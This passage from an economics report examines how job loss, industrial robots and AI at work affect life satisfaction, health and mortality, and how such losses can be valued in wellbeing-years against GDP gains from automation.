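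## What losing or changing work does to people's lives

An income figure corrected for inequality and pollution would still count a job only as a source of pay. Jones and Klenow's welfare measure counts work itself purely as a loss. Most Americans would probably disagree. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, cites a poll in which 67% of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity.

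The psychologist Marie Jahoda proposed in 1981 that a job provides five things besides pay: a structure for the day, contact with others, status, regular activity and a share in a common purpose. David Fryer replied that unemployed people suffer mainly because they are short of money and can't plan ahead. An Australian study of unemployed people supports both views. Financial strain predicted their wellbeing best, but status, time structure and common purpose also mattered.

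### Rating a life from 0 to 10

Economists usually study these losses through people's ratings of their own life satisfaction. A long-running German survey asks the same people every year how satisfied they are with their lives, all things considered, from 0 (completely dissatisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). Among men aged 16 to 60 between 1984 and 2003, the most common answer was 8, the average was about 7.2, and 7% chose 10.

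Life satisfaction is a judgement about a whole life, which can differ from how someone feels during the day. Chan and colleagues describe research in which unemployed people were much less satisfied with their lives than employed people but felt about as good from day to day, because they spent more time on leisure and less on work they disliked. Jones and Klenow's formula is closer to the finding on daily feelings than to the one on life satisfaction.

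### How much unemployment lowers life satisfaction

*Lags and Leads in Life Satisfaction* (Clark, Diener and colleagues, 2008) used the German survey to follow people before and after they lost their jobs. The sample had over 130,000 yearly answers, including those of 1,087 men and 1,019 women who became unemployed. The study compared each person's answers across years, so the results don't simply reflect unhappy people being more likely to lose their jobs. It also held household income and health constant.

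| Time unemployed | Men, compared with having a job | Women, compared with having a job |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | −0.99 | −0.55 |
| 1–2 years | −1.01 | −0.36 |
| 2–3 years | −0.82 | −0.36 |
| 3–4 years | −0.90 | −0.51 |
| 4–5 years | −1.08 | −0.36 |
| 5 years or more | −0.75 | −0.17 |

These losses come on top of any effect of lower income. The figures for long spells are based on few people, especially for women, but men show little sign of getting used to unemployment. In estimates made with the same method, people adapted fully to marriage, divorce and the death of a spouse. Men who would become unemployed within the next year were already 0.27 points less satisfied than usual.

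A layoff lowered satisfaction around the time it happened but had no lasting effect after the researchers accounted for income and whether the person was working again. If this holds for the Marlow agents, the drop in satisfaction beyond what lower pay explains would last a year or so for the 70 who became carers and would continue for the 30 without work.

Some of the loss that remains when income is held constant could still be about money. *Job Loss or Income Loss*, which compared immigrant and native-born men, found that feeling financially strained lowered unemployed men's satisfaction more than the measured fall in income did. Someone whose partner's pay keeps the household income steady may still worry about the mortgage. More secure unemployment benefits might therefore remove part of the one-point loss.

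Researchers disagree about whether the damage outlasts unemployment. Chan and colleagues report that an American study with improved methods found no lasting loss after people returned to work, while a German study using the same methods found a loss that persisted for at least five years. *The long-lasting impact of unemployment on life satisfaction* followed 355 East Germans who were 23 in 1996. Those who had been unemployed were less satisfied in every survey up to 2016, when only 2% of the group were out of work. But the study compared them with people who had not been unemployed, and they may have been less satisfied to begin with.

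The harm extends to health. Danish workers who lost their jobs when a plant closed had a 79% higher risk of dying that year, and their risk was still 11% higher 20 years later. Illness probably didn't cause these job losses, because plants close for reasons that have little to do with any one worker's health. Denmark's generous welfare system evidently didn't prevent the deaths.

### When people do well without a job

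Retired people also have no job, yet most of them are satisfied with their lives. Chan and colleagues report that in one study, wellbeing stayed roughly the same after retirement for about 70% of retirees, fell and then recovered for about 25%, and improved steadily for about 5%. The study included only people who were still alive about eight years after retiring, so it probably missed some of the worst cases. Retirement does seem to speed up the decline of memory and other mental abilities, though.

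Choice explains much of the contrast between retirement and unemployment. Between 20% and 30% of retirees feel they were forced to retire, and they report worse physical and mental health than those who chose to retire, even after researchers control for income and earlier health.

Social expectations also affect how much unemployment harms people. A German study followed unemployed people who reached retirement age and became officially retired. Their income and daily routine barely changed, but their life satisfaction rose significantly. In Britain, unemployment lowered people's wellbeing less when their partner or many others in their region were also out of work. So each displaced worker might suffer less from lost status if automation displaced nearly everyone than if it displaced a small share of workers, as when a country automates call centres but leaves most other work alone.

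Lottery winners show what people do when they can afford to stop working. In American and Swedish studies, with average prizes ranging from just under $400,000 to $7.2 million, 85% to 89% of winners kept working. Many of the Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave or cut their hours. Automation that let people choose shorter hours at the same pay would probably benefit them.

### What industrial robots did to injuries and deaths

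Few studies directly measure how automation affects wellbeing. Those with the strongest designs are about industrial robots, and they find both benefits and harms.

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, compared American areas that were more and less exposed to robots between 2005 and 2011. Nobody records how many robots each area has, so they estimated it:

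exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs in 1990) × (robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationwide)

If a tenth of an area's jobs were in car making and the car industry had 50 robots per 1,000 workers, car making would add 5 to the area's exposure. American robot purchases might reflect something else affecting American industries, such as a sales boom, so the researchers used only the part of the change they could predict from robot adoption in the same industries in Europe.

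The injury data cover about 446,000 yearly reports from workplaces in dangerous industries. The table shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, which is 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers.

| Outcome | Effect of more robots |
|---|---|
| US: injuries per 100 full-time workers | −1.17 (16% of the average) |
| US: injuries leading to time off, lighter duties or a job transfer | −0.84 (20%) |
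| US: injuries leading to time off | No clear effect |
| US: deaths from drugs and alcohol | +10.5% |
| US: days of poor mental health in the past month | +14.9% |
| US: suicides | No clear effect |
| Germany: workers in very physical jobs | −4% |
| Germany: workers reporting a disability | −5% |
| Germany: mental health and life satisfaction | No clear effect |

The injury rate is per worker, so its fall isn't just a result of having fewer workers to injure. The fall also came almost entirely from manufacturing, where the robots were. The team checked whether injuries had already fallen between 1996 and 2001 in areas that would get more robots after 2005, and they had not.

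Gihleb and colleagues value the fall in injuries at about $1.7 billion a year, but that calculation is rough. They apply an estimate from dangerous workplaces to everyone who worked in 2011, which makes the figure too high. They also divide the reduction by seven, which makes the figure too low because by 2011 the full reduction would recur every year.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The think tank ITIF (2025) summarises a study of 15 manufacturing industries in 18 European countries, in which having 10% more robots was associated with about 2% fewer injuries. But *Industrial robots and worker health in China* found that manufacturing workers in regions with more robots reported worse health and were slightly more likely to have a chronic illness.

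O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani studied American deaths between 1993 and 2007 in *Death by Robots?* (2022). According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, they estimated that each extra robot per 1,000 workers led to eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and four more per 100,000 women of that age. Overdoses, suicide, homicide and heart disease all contributed. American firms added about one robot per 1,000 workers over the period, so these figures are also a rough estimate of the total effect on that age group.

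At the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life of $13.7 million, eight deaths per 100,000 amount to a loss of about $1,100 a year for each man in the age group, and four amount to about $550 for each woman. One robot per 1,000 workers prevented injuries worth about $200 a year per worker in the dangerous industries that Gihleb's team sampled. These estimates cover different people and periods, so they can't be combined into a net total, but they suggest that the reduction in injuries did not make up for the deaths among middle-aged Americans. GDP doesn't properly measure either effect, and GDP per person rises slightly when someone who has stopped working dies.

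O'Brien and colleagues found that suicides rose with automation, while Gihleb and colleagues found no clear effect. The studies cover different years, and Gihleb's team didn't look separately at people aged 45 to 54. Both results may also reflect problems in manufacturing areas that robots didn't cause.

Policy seems to have made a large difference. The effect on deaths among middle-aged men was smaller in states with more generous Medicaid (public health insurance for poorer people) and unemployment insurance. Robots in Germany did no measurable harm to mental health, probably because workers exposed to them mostly kept their jobs, while young people starting out went into services. Chan and colleagues cite a similar result for plant closures during the Great Recession, which raised depression almost four times as much among American workers as among European ones. These findings make it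 hard to say that robots as such raise or lower wellbeing, because robots did more harm where losing a job also meant losing income and medical care.

### AI at work

Research on AI is weaker, because it mostly compares people or countries at a single point in time. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit* used data on more than 8,000 employees in 27 European countries. Those more exposed to AI, automated task allocation and automated tracking were slightly less satisfied with their lives and felt less secure financially. But the data gave little support to the proposed explanation that workers felt threatened by AI.

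*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) describes a study of 137 countries that found lower life satisfaction where AI adoption was higher. Countries that adopt AI quickly differ from others in many ways, so this is poor evidence that AI lowered life satisfaction.

How much control workers have may matter more for their wellbeing than whether they use AI. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) reviewed 87 papers on AI and workers' wellbeing and found that the same system tended to help people who could decide how to use it and burden those who could not. A call-center agent who chooses when to ask an AI assistant for help might enjoy the job more, while one whose AI sets the pace and monitors every call might want to leave. The company could report the same gain in output either way. Most of the 87 papers also looked at workers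 at only one point in time, so part of the pattern may be that people who already like their jobs feel more in control.

Some evidence suggests that automation can reduce drudgery. In the survey described earlier, workers who saved time with AI were more satisfied with their jobs. Chan and colleagues also report that people retiring from physically demanding jobs with little autonomy often gain a sense of purpose. Automating such work could therefore improve lives, provided the people who did it have an acceptable alternative.

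### Putting a price on a year of lower satisfaction

The British Treasury's wellbeing guidance measures such effects in wellbeing-years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction for one year. *Measuring life satisfaction*, from the British housing charity HACT, gives the recommended value as £13,000, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The low figure comes from the value the government already put on a year of good health, and the high one from research on how much people's satisfaction rises with their income.

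Suppose that half of Marlow's 30 unemployed agents are men, that they all stay out of work for the year, and that they react as the Germans did.

1. **Points lost:** 15 men × 0.99 + 15 women × 0.55 = 23.1 wellbeing-years.
2. **Value:** 23.1 × £13,000 = about £300,000, within a range of £231,000 to £370,000.
3. **In dollars:** at $1.30 to the pound, about $390,000.

The German estimates hold income constant, so this loss is in addition to the $1.2 million in pay that the 30 agents lost, and it increases the harm to them by about a third. It equals 19% of the $2.1 million rise in real GDP. If none of the 100 agents had found work, the loss would be about £1 million and real GDP wouldn't change.

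The price per point is the weakest step, because it depends on how much extra income raises satisfaction, and estimates of that vary widely. In Clark's regressions, an extra 1,000 a month of household income raised satisfaction by only 0.003 points in one version and 0.021 in another. Taken literally, the first estimate means it would take about 330,000 extra a month to make up for a man's unemployment. The effect probably looks so small because year-to-year changes in survey income contain many errors and temporary swings.

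The UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* therefore recommends a range of values for a point of life satisfaction, with the price per point the same however satisfied a person already is. A point is worth £13,000 for a cleaner and a shareholder alike, whereas measures based on what people would pay tend to give more weight to the rich.

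### Whether growth raises life satisfaction

The Easterlin paradox, described earlier, casts doubt on the idea that automation will eventually make people more satisfied by raising their country's income. Richard Easterlin first reported the paradox in 1974, using American surveys from 1946 to 1970.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers answered in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that satisfaction rises with income at a similar rate within countries and between them, and that it tends to rise as a country's economy grows. A 10% increase in income goes with about the same gain in satisfaction for a rich person as for a poor one. With Daniel Sacks, they later estimated that satisfaction rises by roughly 0.35 standard deviations for each unit of log income. They also argued that Japan, often cited as an example of growth that didn't make people happier, looked that way partly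 because the wording of its survey questions had changed.

Easterlin and his co-authors replied that the link between growth and satisfaction over time is mainly short-run. Satisfaction falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, so a survey series that begins in a slump will show the economy and satisfaction rising together. The series for several former communist countries begin just after their economies collapsed. Easterlin's group found no clear link over periods of ten years or more.

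China is perhaps the most relevant case for automation. Income per head multiplied during the 1990s and 2000s, yet life satisfaction fell for about a decade before partly recovering. Easterlin and his colleagues linked the fall to the loss of secure jobs and the benefits that state firms had provided. Satisfaction might have fallen further without the growth.

More recent work by Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found that happiness keeps rising with income well above $100,000 a year for most Americans, though not for the unhappiest group. This doesn't settle the dispute, because it compares people at one time, and Easterlin never denied that richer people are happier. Both sides accept that average happiness in the United States has not risen with GDP. Stevenson and Wolfers treat this as an exception to be explained partly by the unequal distribution of American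 growth, while Easterlin treats it as typical.

### Would the measure pick up a large gain?

Even on Stevenson and Wolfers's view, the expected changes are small. One standard deviation in the German data is about 1.8 points, so their slope is equivalent to 0.63 points for each unit of log income. The next table applies this to the Anthropic Institute's three scenarios for 2030 and assumes, generously, that everyone's income grows by the same percentage. The last column shows how many people each of two surveys would need for the change to exceed the margin of error.

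| Scenario | Rise in GDP | Rise in average satisfaction | People needed in each survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6% | 0.01 | About 250,000 |
| Substantial | 8.3% | 0.05 | About 10,000 |
| Extreme | 32.4% | 0.18 | About 800 |

Ordinary national surveys would not detect the modest gain, so a government that relied on life satisfaction data could wait years to learn whether automation was working.

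In the extreme scenario, average satisfaction falls once unemployment and unequal gains are counted, even though GDP rises by a third. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, Atkinson's measure with a parameter of 1, which also uses log incomes, rose by about 2%, and this would raise average satisfaction by 0.014 points. But the number of unemployed people rises from 34 to 107, and at an average loss of 0.77 points each, this lowers average satisfaction by 0.056 points. The net effect is a fall of about 0.04 points. This assumes that AI unemployment would feel like German unemployment in the 1980s and 1990s, but the stigma might well fade if so many people were out of work.

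Adaptation makes life satisfaction ratings harder to interpret, because a rating that returns to its old level doesn't prove that the change has stopped mattering. Satisfaction falls sharply when a spouse dies and largely recovers after two years, but few widows would say they had lost nothing. People who get used to dull work, lower pay or a four-day week may also return to their old rating.

One person's 7 may also be another's 8, although following the same people over time removes differences that stay fixed. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang developed a more basic objection in 2019, that the steps on the scale may not be equal. Suppose everyone in one town answers 7, while half of another town answers 6 and half 8. The averages are the same, but if the step from 7 to 8 is larger than the step from 6 to 7, the second town is better off. Clark and colleagues checked for this by recording only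 whether people answered 8 or more, and the pattern for unemployment was very similar. Unequal steps alone are also unlikely to explain a drop of a full point that lasts for years, but the objection is more serious for a change of 0.05 points.

The scale also has a ceiling. If satisfaction rose by 0.63 points per unit of log income, the average German man would reach 10 after income had doubled about six and a half times, and his answer could rise no further. Long before then, people would probably have changed what they meant by a 10, since they can only compare their lives with lives they know of. In 1835, Nathan Rothschild could have rated his life at 9 without knowing of the antibiotics that might have prevented his death from an infection a year later.

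Summing satisfaction over all the years people live, rather than averaging it over those alive, would capture the benefit of a cure for such an infection. A person who lived another 20 years at a rating of 9 would add 180 points. But summing this way treats a life rated 0 as equal to being dead. If most people would put that point at 2 instead, the 20 years would add only 140 points.
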